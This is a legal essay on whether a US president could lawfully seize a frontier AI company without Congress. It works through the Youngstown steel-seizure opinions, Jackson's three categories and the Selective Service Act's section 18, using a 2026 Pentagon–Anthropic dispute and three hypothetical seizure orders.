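# Presidential power to seize an AI company without Congress: the Youngstown framework

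## What would a presidential seizure of an AI company involve?

In American public law, the government seizes a company when it takes possession of the company's property and operates it, whether or not it also takes ownership. The leading authority on whether a president may do this without Congress is the US Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. No president has seized an AI company, but in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a mobilization law against one.

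### The threat of February 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its products. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of some or all defense contracting. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilization, to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to serve the military without restrictions. Neither side disputes what Hegseth said at the meeting, according to the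 US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

By then, Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions on military use, but it still refused to supply Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that present models are too unreliable for such weapons. He objected to the surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. A senior Pentagon official responded in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech* (2026) that military operations need tools without built-in limits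 and that the military is responsible for keeping the use lawful. At the meeting, Hegseth said more bluntly that he had other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over his department.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that both sides agreed the department could stop buying Claude and use another supplier. The Defense Production Act threat, by contrast, would have taken away Anthropic's freedom to end the relationship. Michigan Public (2026) reported that officials planned to keep using the company's tools regardless of its wishes. Amodei noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

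Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which Anthropic challenged in court. Trump also warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate while agencies phased Claude out. Neither man cited a statute in his announcement.

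Hegseth threatened to dictate the terms on which Anthropic served the military, not to take over the company. Its owners would have continued to run everything else. But his reasoning, that the military needs the product and the owner's conditions are in the way, would apply equally to a seizure.

### What there is to seize

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its central asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The lab also has code for training and serving models, computing power, offices, and contracts with suppliers and customers.

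A lab may own little of the computing it uses. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for a stock offering to describe a company that runs mostly on other companies' machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its three main cloud suppliers, and SpaceX has agreed to provide access to up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic will also lease the data centers it is now planning for itself. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Google develops frontier models too, but it has its own data centers, so the inventory would look different there.

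A presidential order that named only Anthropic would give the government Anthropic's rights under its leases, but Amazon or SpaceX would still own the hardware. The government would need those suppliers to keep providing the hardware voluntarily, or it would need a second order covering them, and each additional company could sue.

The leases also require payment. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure. Its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If enough of them left a government-run lab, the money for the leases would have to come from another source.

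Taking only the model's weights and leaving the company alone could be enough for some purposes. In one sense, the Pentagon already had most of what that would give it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on defense systems ends once it provides the model. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. Only the contract held the Pentagon to the two restrictions.

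But a copy of the weights also has limits. Some of Claude's caution comes from training and is part of the weights, so changing a contract would not remove it. Anthropic also trains new models to replace old ones rather than updating a single program, so officials who took only the weights would hold a model that fell further behind with each release. To stay at the frontier, they would need the working company, including its researchers, who are not property and can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* raises this difficulty about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. The problem seems at least as serious in the United States, where a rival lab nearby may be hiring.

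### How seizure differs from other kinds of control

"Nationalization" can mean several things, which the law treats differently. The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as the most extreme of many government controls and predicts that Washington will try milder ones first. A useful way to tell these controls apart is to ask who runs the company day to day.

Under regulation, the owners still run the company, within limits that the government sets. In June 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the company had judged ready for release. By October the administration had gone further, using an unpublished framework to operate what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models. Officials do not take possession of anything under these measures, but the measures are strong, and owners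 who cannot release their product may not feel much freer than if the government had taken over the company.

In a compelled sale, the government forces the owner to sell the business to another private owner, who then controls it.

In part-ownership, the government becomes a shareholder, usually by agreement with the company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts 40 companies in which Washington had acquired stakes by November 2026. The first was the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9 percent of it for $8.9 billion, much of which came from grants already promised to Intel. Trump has spoken warmly of doing something similar with AI companies, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him in June 2026 calling such a partnership "a beautiful thing." A large shareholder can greatly influence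 management through votes and agreements, but the company's own executives continue to run the business.

In a seizure the executives answer to a government official. They may well be the same executives, as they were in 1952.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The steel case began as a dispute over a labor contract. On 18 December 1951 the United Steelworkers gave notice that they would strike when their agreements with the steel companies expired at the end of the month. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and on 22 December Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that tried to limit pay increases during the Korean War. The board's report did not produce a settlement either. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

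With a few hours to spare, Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on 8 April, directing Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. At 10:30 that night, in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, Truman (1952) said that the country had no stockpile of the kinds of steel its defense needed, and that a shutdown would stop production of the shells and bombs going to soldiers in Korea. A photograph held by the Truman Library (1952) shows Sawyer signing the orders that informed 74 steel companies they were in the government's possession.

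Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer called on the president of each company to serve as operating manager for the United States. The managers kept collecting and paying out money in their companies' names, existing contracts stayed in force, and the companies could still pay dividends. Sawyer was to return each plant once he judged that the national defense no longer required the government to hold it. He gained the right to direct the managers and, most importantly, to set the terms of employment, which the companies and the union were fighting about. The union supported the seizure, so the workers had no reason to walk out, but a president who seized an AI lab could not count on similar support from its employees.

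The next morning, Truman told Congress in his *Special Message to the Congress Reporting on the Situation* (1952) that government operation of the mills was "thoroughly distasteful" and that he wanted it to end as soon as possible. He added that Congress might wish to provide a different solution, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 30 April a federal district judge in Washington, David Pine, barred Sawyer from keeping the plants. The court of appeals suspended that injunction the same day, five to four. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. It let the government keep the mills in the meantime but forbade any wage increase, which defeated much of the purpose of holding them. The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May. On 2 June they ruled, six to three, that Truman had no power to issue the order, and he gave the mills back at once.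 Eight days later he reported to a joint session of Congress on a steel strike.

Youngstown took 55 days from the seizure order to final judgment, which is very fast for constitutional litigation. The delay did limited harm to the remedy because the steel companies got back the same furnaces. A similar delay would be a bigger problem with model weights, because officials could copy them in the first hours of a seizure, and a court that ordered their return eight weeks later would have to make sure no copy remained.

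### Where a president's authority comes from

An executive order is a written direction from the president to the officials who work under him. He can use one only to exercise power he already has. The Supreme Court started from this principle in 1952, when it said that Truman's authority to issue the order, if he had any, had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, including laws authorizing the government to take private property for public use. It also gives Congress control of spending, since no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. In April 1952, while the courts were still considering the steel seizure, the Senate took up amendments that would have restricted the use of appropriated funds to operate the mills. Truman (1952) warned of serious consequences in *Letter to the President of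 the Senate Concerning Government Operation*. A frontier lab with Anthropic's computing bills would be far more vulnerable to such a vote than the steel mills were, at least once its own revenue no longer covered its costs.

The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power," requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and makes him commander of the armed forces. None of these clauses mentions seizing a business. Truman's order cited the Constitution and laws of the United States without naming a statute. Two statutes then let a president take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted that those conditions had not been met. They argued that he had inherent power, meaning authority that the Constitution gives the president without any statute.

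A president who lacks the authority to seize a company does not gain it by offering to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but that requirement is a condition on takings that are otherwise authorized.

### Three hypothetical orders

Suppose a president signs an order, modeled on Truman's, directing a cabinet secretary to take possession of a frontier lab's weights, code, offices and contract rights, and to operate the business. The executives stay on under the secretary's direction, and the shareholders keep their shares. Whether the order is legal will depend on when the president signs it and what authority he cites, so it helps to consider three versions.

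- Order A comes in peacetime. The president declares that the lab's models are too important to national security to remain under private control, and he cites only the Constitution.
- Order B comes after the lab has failed to fill a $200 million military order, and the president cites a statute. The sum matches the ceiling on each of the contracts that the Pentagon awarded in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
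- Order C comes during an armed attack on the United States, with the president directing the country's defense as commander in chief.

Order A's legal basis is the closest to Truman's, but its facts are weaker, because he had troops in combat and faced a strike due at midnight. Order B raises the question of whether Congress has already granted the power, and on what conditions. Truman's lawyers abandoned that question in 1952. Order C has the strongest facts of the three, and a court would have to decide how much an attack on American soil adds to the president's own powers.

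## What did the Supreme Court decide in the 1952 steel case, and which opinion governs?

The six Supreme Court justices who ruled against Truman gave different reasons. Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court. Felix Frankfurter, William Douglas, Robert Jackson and Harold Burton joined it, but each also wrote a separate opinion. Tom Clark agreed only with the result and wrote his own opinion. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton dissented.

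Five of the nine justices endorsed Black's reasoning, and lower courts must ordinarily follow reasoning that a majority has endorsed. Later courts have nevertheless relied mostly on Jackson's concurrence. Truman lost under either opinion, but the choice between them could matter if a president seized an AI lab and Congress had never addressed the subject.

### Black: the president cannot make law

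Truman's lawyers first argued that the courts did not need to rule yet, because the companies could sue for money if the seizure turned out to be illegal. Black doubted that owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, and he expected the damage from government operation of a working business to be difficult or impossible to measure. A frontier lab could make the point about measurement more strongly, since a copy of its model weights that officials might already have shared would be hard to price. Frankfurter added that if judges stayed out whenever the government pleaded a great public interest, they would never examine a disputed power, because presidents claim such powers only when they see one.

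With no statute to rely on, the government argued that the president's constitutional powers, taken together, implied the power to seize the mills. Black disagreed. He reasoned that cases about generals in a theater of war did not establish that a commander in chief could take over factories at home to stop a strike, and that the duty to execute the laws assumes someone else has made them. Black wrote that the president's own part in lawmaking is to recommend bills and to veto them.

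Black found support in the wording of Truman's order. Like a statute, the order gave reasons for a policy, laid down rules, and authorized Sawyer to issue further regulations. Congress could have adopted the same policy, but Truman had adopted it himself and ordered it carried out. Black spent little time on the government's historical examples. Even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, he wrote, Congress had not lost its exclusive authority to make the laws.

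This strict rule applies however serious the emergency is and whether or not Congress has considered and rejected seizure, although Black mentioned that Congress had done so in 1947. Its weak point is the line between making law and executing it, because officials who carry out a statute constantly make rules of their own, and a president can usually name some law that his order helps to carry out. Even Frankfurter, who joined Black's opinion, thought the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than it might suggest.

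### Douglas: only the branch that pays can take

Douglas agreed with Black and added an argument based on the Fifth Amendment. When the government takes possession of a plant, even for a week, it owes the owner compensation, and the president cannot raise the revenue to pay it. Douglas therefore concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or make lawful one that a president has already carried out.

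On this view, an emergency may require action, but it does not change who has the authority to act. Douglas conceded that Congress is slow and that delay might reduce production or even lead to deaths. He also warned that although Truman had used the power to get steelworkers a raise, a later president might use it to hold wages down or break unions.

Vinson answered Douglas's argument about money. If a taking is otherwise lawful, he wrote, the owners are sure of compensation, so the Fifth Amendment is no obstacle. He also cited an 1872 case in which the Court approved payment for three river steamers that army quartermasters had seized on grounds of military necessity. That case suggests the government can owe money for a seizure that Congress had not approved in advance, at least in wartime. No other justice signed Douglas's opinion, so its force depends on whether later judges find it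 persuasive. They might find it more persuasive for an AI lab than for a steel mill, because a president who took over Anthropic would put the government in charge of the company's huge computing commitments without Congress having voted on any of them.

### Frankfurter, Burton and Clark: Congress had already chosen

Three of the concurring justices focused less on absolute limits on presidential power than on what Congress had already done about strikes and seizures.

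Frankfurter declined to define the president's powers. He counted at least 16 statutes since 1916 in which Congress had allowed the executive to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities (FindLaw text). Congress had always attached limits, such as a fixed period, a defined emergency, or an owner's refusal to fill government orders. In 1947 it considered granting a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and decided not to. Frankfurter treated this refusal as equivalent to a written prohibition, and he would not let the president infer the same power from another law.

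Frankfurter also declined to decide what a president could do if Congress had passed no relevant legislation, or whether a president could seize property for a short, explicitly temporary period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. He did not say that such a temporary seizure would be lawful, but because he left the question open, a government lawyer drafting Order A today would probably add an expiry date.

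Burton's reasoning was similar to Frankfurter's. He noted that Congress had prescribed specific procedures for strikes that endangered the nation, had left seizure out of them, and had reserved for itself the decision whether to allow seizure in a particular crisis. He distinguished this case from an emergency for which Congress had outlined no policy, and from an imminent invasion or attack, on which he expressed no view.

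Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, a case from the early 1800s. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but the navy, following the president's instructions, captured the Flying Fish as it was coming from one. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had power to order such captures if Congress had said nothing. Since Congress had specified which ships the navy could take, the president's instructions could not make the capture legal. Clark concluded that when Congress has laid down procedures for a type of crisis, the president must follow them, and that when it has not, his power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation."

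Clark presumably did not join Black's opinion because he thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority of his own in a grave emergency. He was the only member of the majority to say so plainly. By Clark's reasoning, Truman lost because Congress had provided three procedures and none of them authorized the seizure as he carried it out.

### Vinson: the president may hold things together until Congress acts

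Vinson read the same statutes and drew the opposite conclusion. Congress had allowed the seizure of plants that failed to fill defense orders, even when the particular order was not crucial. He found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to forbid seizure when the whole defense program was at stake, and no statute said that it had. He added that the companies admitted the 1947 procedures were not mandatory, and that Truman had used another procedure Congress provided, which postponed the strike for 99 days, compared with at most 80 under the 1947 law.

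Vinson rested the seizure on the president's duty to execute the laws, by which he meant Congress's programs as a whole rather than one particular law. Since June 1950, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for American defense and military aid to allies, and it had set up a program to control prices. A strike would have stopped the military production Congress had funded, and Truman believed the price increase the steel companies wanted would have wrecked the price controls. Truman's seizure of the mills kept both programs going until Congress could choose what to do, which Vinson compared to a court order that preserves the status quo during a lawsuit. Truman had also promised to accept whatever Congress decided. Vinson thought the majority had reduced the president to a messenger boy who could only write to Congress and wait.

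The evidence helped his argument. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett had sworn that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steel went into military products, and nobody had disputed the figure.

The three dissenters might well have voted against a president who signed Order A. Vinson stressed in his dissent that he was not defending a president who acted "solely on the basis of his own notions of the public welfare." Order A comes close to that description, since the president does not identify any program of Congress that will collapse without the seizure and has not offered to give the lab back if Congress objects.

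### Jackson's three categories

As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had publicly defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, which Truman's lawyers cited as their chief precedent. Jackson replied that the facts were different and that a judge should not treat an advocate's public statements as law, even if he had been the advocate.

His own approach began from the idea that a president's powers are not fixed. They grow or shrink according to whether he acts together with Congress or against it. Jackson sorted the possible situations into three groups, which he admitted were "somewhat over-simplified":

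1. In the first category, the president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. He then has all of his own power plus everything that Congress can delegate to him. Courts presume that a seizure of this kind is valid, and anyone who attacks it carries a heavy burden. If the challenger wins anyway, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. In the second category, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on his own independent powers. But there is what Jackson called a zone of twilight, where the president and Congress may share authority or where no one is certain which of them has it. If Congress does nothing, its inaction may in practice make room for the president. Jackson expected the outcome in such cases to depend more on events than on abstract legal theory.
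3. In the third category, the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on his own constitutional powers minus any powers that Congress has over the same matter.

The third category severely limits the president, leaving him only the powers that Congress could not have taken from him by statute. Suppose the Constitution lets a president take over a factory in an emergency and also lets Congress make laws about such takeovers. While Congress is silent, the president can use his share of that authority. Once Congress has ruled out the method he wants to use, he can no longer rely on the shared authority, and a court can uphold him only if it finds that Congress had no right to legislate on the subject at all.

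Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category by ruling out the other two. The first did not apply because the government admitted that Congress had not authorized the seizure. The second did not apply because Congress had legislated on seizures, so Truman could not claim that its silence had invited his action. Congress had provided for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, for condemning facilities through eminent domain, and for a separate procedure to protect the general economy when a strike threatened it. Truman used none of these, and the method he chose was inconsistent with them.

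This left the third category, so the seizure could stand only if the President's power to seize strike-bound industries was beyond Congress's control. Jackson found no such power in the clauses the government relied on. The government's brief read the executive power clause as granting every executive power a government could have. Jackson asked why, if that were right, the framers had listed particular powers, including some trifling ones. The commander in chief clause did not help in a dispute about supplies, because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supporting armies. The duty to execute the laws extends only as far as there are laws to execute.

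Jackson also rejected the claim that emergencies create inherent power. Congress could grant emergency powers quickly and had often done so. In 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 statutes that gave the executive special powers in a war or an emergency. Jackson argued that a statute lets the public find out how far the power goes and lets the people affected learn their rights, while no one could say how far a power without a statute would extend.

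### How the concurrence became the usual test

A concurring opinion is not binding by itself. Jackson's became law because later majorities of the Court adopted it. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, a few academics praised the concurrence when it appeared, but it attracted little other attention until Chief Justice Warren Burger quoted it in *United States v. Nixon* in 1974. In 1981 the Court used Jackson's three categories in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, which upheld a president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran.

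The Supreme Court adopted Jackson's categories most clearly in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of a group of Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The justices began with Black's sentence that presidential authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, which they called a first principle. They then described Jackson's categories as "the accepted framework" for judging presidential action.

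The government argued that the treaties behind the international ruling implied a grant of authority, which would have put Bush in the first category. The Court disagreed because the Senate had approved those treaties on the understanding that they would not work as domestic law without further legislation. When Bush tried to give them that effect on his own, he acted against the Senate's implied will, which put him in the third category. The government also claimed that Congress had acquiesced in similar actions by earlier presidents. The Court answered that acquiescence matters when Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and here Congress had implicitly denied it. The Court added that the earlier actions were too different to count.

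The Supreme Court used both opinions in *Medellin*. It took from Black the rule about where presidential power must come from, and quoted his statement that the duty to execute the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker." It took from Jackson the method for deciding how much power a president has in a given situation. But Black's opinion no longer describes the law on one point. He gave past practice no weight, whereas the Court acknowledged in 2008 that a long, unbroken practice known to Congress can help define the executive power. That idea comes from Frankfurter's concurrence.

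A president in the third category can sometimes win, as one did in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law letting American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The executive branch refused to follow it because no president had recognized any country's sovereignty over the city. Harrington (2017), in *Decisionmaking at the Lowest Ebb*, recounts that the Supreme Court first ruled, in 2012, that courts could hear the dispute. Three years later the government conceded that it was acting against the will of Congress, but it won because the Court found that only the president has the power to recognize foreign governments.

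Dissenting in the passport case, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs, according to an excerpt reprinted by the National Constitution Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) noted that the Court's reasoning could arguably help the executive branch in later disputes like it. That reasoning would give a president only weak support for seizing an AI lab, even if he described the seizure as a move against a foreign rival. The case concerned recognition, which is a statement about which foreign government is legitimate, and the justices found textual support for the president's control of it in his power to receive ambassadors. A seizure changes the property rights of Americans at home, on which Congress has legislated for more than a century. The Court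 also said that a president does not escape the ordinary checks of Congress merely because foreign affairs are involved.

### Do the categories decide cases or only label them?

Lawyers agree that Jackson's categories are the standard starting point. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls them the gold standard, though the center is named for Jackson and may be partial to him. Lawyers disagree about how much the categories help decide cases.

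One view is that a judge reaches the real decision before naming a category, by working out what Congress wanted, often from statutes that do not mention the problem. The 1952 opinions support this. Jackson and Vinson looked at the same seizure statutes, but Jackson concluded that Congress had already covered the field, while Vinson found no prohibition. They could not have used the three categories to determine which reading was right. In the passport case, everyone agreed on the category, but the justices still had to examine the text of the Constitution, earlier decisions and two centuries of practice to decide whether the president's power was exclusive. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote for the Court in *Dames & Moore*, thought that real cases fall along a spectrum from authorization to prohibition rather than neatly into three categories.

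The other view is that the category matters because it determines which arguments the president may use. *Medellin* is good evidence for this. Once the justices found that Bush was acting against the implied will of the Senate, the government's argument that Congress had acquiesced by staying silent failed at the first step.

The second view seems stronger for cases in Jackson's third category than for cases in his second. A president who defies Congress has to prove that his power is exclusive, which is a demanding but fairly clear test. Jackson offered much less guidance for a president who acts when Congress is silent, and his remark that events will probably decide such cases reads more like a prediction than a rule. He also gave a reason to be careful about treating silence as consent. A president leads a party as well as a government, and party loyalty often gives him control over Congress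 that the Constitution does not. If his party controls Congress and says nothing about a seizure, its members may approve of it, or they may simply not want to oppose him.

Judges on opposite sides now readily cite Jackson, as the tariff litigation of 2026 shows. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the Court had to decide whether Congress had granted that power in a 1977 emergency statute. It held that Congress had not. Roberts, in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented with two others, relied on a footnote in which Jackson accepted that Congress may delegate power more freely in foreign affairs than at home. The Regulatory Review's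 *Seeing the Trees, But Ignoring the Forest* (2026) argued that none of the opinions came close to matching Jackson's candor about presidential power and party politics.

Kavanaugh's use of the footnote would not easily apply to Order A. The footnote is about how broadly Congress may delegate its power, and a president who signs Order A does not claim that Congress has delegated any.

### Order A under Black's test and under Jackson's

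Under Black's test, Order A fails because the president cites no statute and no clause of the Constitution allows him to take over a business. He has adopted a policy of his own and told a cabinet secretary to carry it out. A judge would not need to know whether Congress had ever discussed AI, or how many companies earlier presidents had seized.

The president's lawyers could try to make the order look less like a statute by naming a single company, leaving out the statement of policy and dropping the power to issue regulations. The order would probably still fail, because Black also treated the taking of private property for public use as something for Congress to authorize.

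A court today would more likely begin with Jackson's categories, and it would then have to determine what Congress had done. The lab's lawyers would define the subject broadly, as the seizure of private industry. Congress has legislated on that subject many times and set conditions, and a president who ignores them is acting against its will. He would need an exclusive power to take over American companies, and Jackson found none even during the Korean War. The government's lawyers would define the subject narrowly, as control over frontier AI models. They would say that the Congresses that passed the twentieth-century seizure laws were thinking about steel, coal and munitions, and that their silence about AI leaves the president in Jackson's "zone of twilight."

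If the judge accepted the narrow definition, the government could use arguments that Black would have excluded, including past seizures, Congress's failure to object, and the urgency of events. It would still have to identify some independent presidential power, since congressional silence does not create one. The president would probably lose in the second category too, because Jackson's reading of the executive power clause would count against Order A there as much as in the third, and the order does not respond to a war or an imminent shutdown.

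The president might lose more slowly, however, under Jackson's second category than under Black's test. A company that asks for a preliminary injunction generally has to show that it is likely to win. Under Black's test, the lab could show this from the text of the order alone. Under Jackson's second category, the judge would have to weigh the history of seizures and the president's account of the danger, parts of which the government might call secret. A judge who was unsure could let officials keep the lab, and access to its weights, while the case continued.

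## Do wartime laws still on the books let a president take possession of an AI company?

Order A fails largely because the president cites no statute. Several statutes do let a president take possession of private property for defense. A president who meets their conditions acts in Jackson's first category, where courts presume a seizure valid. But Congress wrote these laws for factories, mines, radio stations and telephone lines, and an AI lab fits some of their terms better than others.

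### Section 18: possession without a war

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a law mainly about drafting soldiers, covers industry. It is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*, and requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It was one of the two seizure statutes whose conditions Truman's lawyers admitted they had not met, as the Supreme Court noted in 1952.

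A president who relies on section 18 has to go through four steps:

1. He determines that national security calls for prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials." Congress must have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to other agencies.
2. Through the head of any agency, he places a compulsory order with a company operating "a plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce them. The company must be told that the order comes under section 18.
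3. The company refuses or fails to fill the order. It might put other customers first, miss the deadline, deliver the wrong kind, quality or quantity, or refuse to sell at the negotiated price or one fixed later as fair.
4. The president may then take immediate possession of any plant, mine or other facility "of such person" and have an agency operate it to produce what the government requires.

The owner keeps title and receives a fair rent. Anyone, including a company officer, who willfully refuses to carry out a valid order commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. If Hegseth had sent Anthropic a valid section 18 order in February 2026 instead of an ultimatum, Amodei's public refusal could have exposed him to prosecution. Many executives would presumably comply before the government had to seize anything.

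An ordinary contract does not trigger section 18. The agreements the Pentagon signed with four labs in 2025 were not section 18 orders, and a lab that broke one would face the usual contract remedies. Order B works only if the unfilled $200 million order was a section 18 order from the day officials placed it.

The word "exclusively" is more naturally read as describing the purchase than the product. On that reading, frontier models could qualify despite their millions of civilian users, just as boots bought for the army would qualify even though civilians wear boots. The government's lawyers would still have to point to an act of Congress authorizing the purchase, and an order for models that civilian agencies would share might not qualify.

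### Counting the days for Order B

In 1973 Congress added a waiting period for large orders. The president may not place an order requiring payments of more than $25 million until he has notified the armed services committees of both houses in writing and 60 days of continuous session have then passed without either house adopting a resolution of disapproval. The order behind Order B is for eight times that amount.

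The 60-day count includes weekends and short breaks and skips only days when either house is adjourned for more than three days to a fixed date. If the president notifies the committees on 1 July and neither house takes a long adjournment, the sixtieth day is 30 August. If the houses adjourn for the five weeks from 1 August to 4 September, the count pauses at 30 days, resumes on 5 September and reaches 60 on 4 October, 95 calendar days after the notice.

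That figure assumes a real adjournment. In recent years both houses have usually held pro forma sessions through their summer breaks, meeting for a few minutes every few days. If no adjournment exceeds three days, every day counts, and the wait falls back to 60 days while most members are at home. A final adjournment lengthens the wait because it breaks the session. A count that began in November would probably have to start again in January and would end in early March.

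Even the shorter wait is longer than the 55 days the entire steel case took, and officials must wait it out before placing the order. In the 95-day example, they could place the order on 5 October. If they allowed 30 days for delivery and the lab missed the deadline, the president could take possession after 4 November. If the lab refused the order on 5 October, he could take possession that day.

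The disapproval mechanism is probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a similar veto by a single house, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. If a court struck down this mechanism too, it would have to decide how much of the 1973 amendment remains. The president's lawyers could argue that the whole amendment is invalid, so he can place an order of any size immediately, as he could between 1948 and 1973. The lab could argue that Congress would never have allowed large orders without a veto, so the power to place them is also invalid.

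The most likely result falls between these positions, with the president still required to notify the committees and wait 60 days but free to ignore a resolution from one house. To stop him, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over his veto, or withhold the money. The Court in *Chadha* accepted laws that make the executive report a decision and wait, and a Congress that wanted a check on large orders would presumably have preferred a waiting period to no check at all.

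Section 18 also requires the president to consult the National Security Resources Board. A 1953 reorganization plan abolished the board and, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, ended the consultation duty. A lab could challenge the plan because presidents issued such plans under a law that relied on a legislative veto, but Congress ratified them all in 1984.

### Would splitting the order avoid the wait?

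Officials could try to buy the same $200 million of goods through eight orders of $25 million each. Read literally, the law allows this, because the waiting period covers only an order that requires payments "in excess of" $25 million, and that threshold applies to each order, not to the government's total purchases from a company. A judge might still treat eight orders sent on the same day for parts of one system as a single order, because otherwise officials could avoid the 1973 amendment whenever they liked.

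A president who wants the company more than the goods has an easier route, because he needs only one unfilled order and section 18 does not limit the seizure based on the order's size. If a lab refused a $20 million order, he could claim the same facilities as if the order were for $200 million. He might also write an order that requires payment of $20 million and gives the government options to buy another $180 million later. The options arguably would not count toward the threshold, because it concerns required payments.

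The notice rule therefore gives a lab weak protection. The lab would do better to fill the order, because a company that delivers on time, even under protest, gives the president no ground for taking possession and can argue about the price afterward. This works only if the lab can accept what the order demands. Anthropic could hand over another copy of Claude without much difficulty, but it would find it much harder to accept an order for a version retrained to choose and attack targets with no human involved.

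Section 18 covers failure as well as refusal, so a lab that tried in good faith to build the model and could not would also risk seizure. It would argue that it never operated a facility "capable of producing" what officials ordered. The president may answer that the facility can be "readily converted" to the task, and a court might hesitate to overrule him on such a technical judgment.

Even if the government followed every step, section 18 would not support all of Order B. Truman's order covered the steel companies' "plants, facilities, and other property," and Order B similarly covers a lab's weights, code, offices and contract rights. Section 18 covers only plants, mines and other facilities, which the government may operate for the production it needs. It does not expressly let the government collect a lab's subscription revenue, take over its contracts with commercial customers or run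 its consumer business. A judge could uphold possession of the offices and strike down the rest of the order.

### Are model weights "articles or materials"?

Section 18 does not define articles or materials, and a lab would argue that both words refer to physical goods. Congress put them alongside plants, mines and production in 1948, when nobody was selling software. The lab could also cite *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a 1930 trade law meant material things, and so did not include digital files sent over the internet.

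The government could respond by ordering a physical drive that holds the weights. In *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), a patent case, the Supreme Court distinguished software in the abstract from a copy of it, and accepted that a copy could be a component of a machine. A lab can produce drives holding Claude's weights in a stated quantity and deliver them by a stated date. The armed forces of 1948 also bought maps, training films and codebooks for the information they carried, and it would be odd if section 18 covered a codebook but not a drive.

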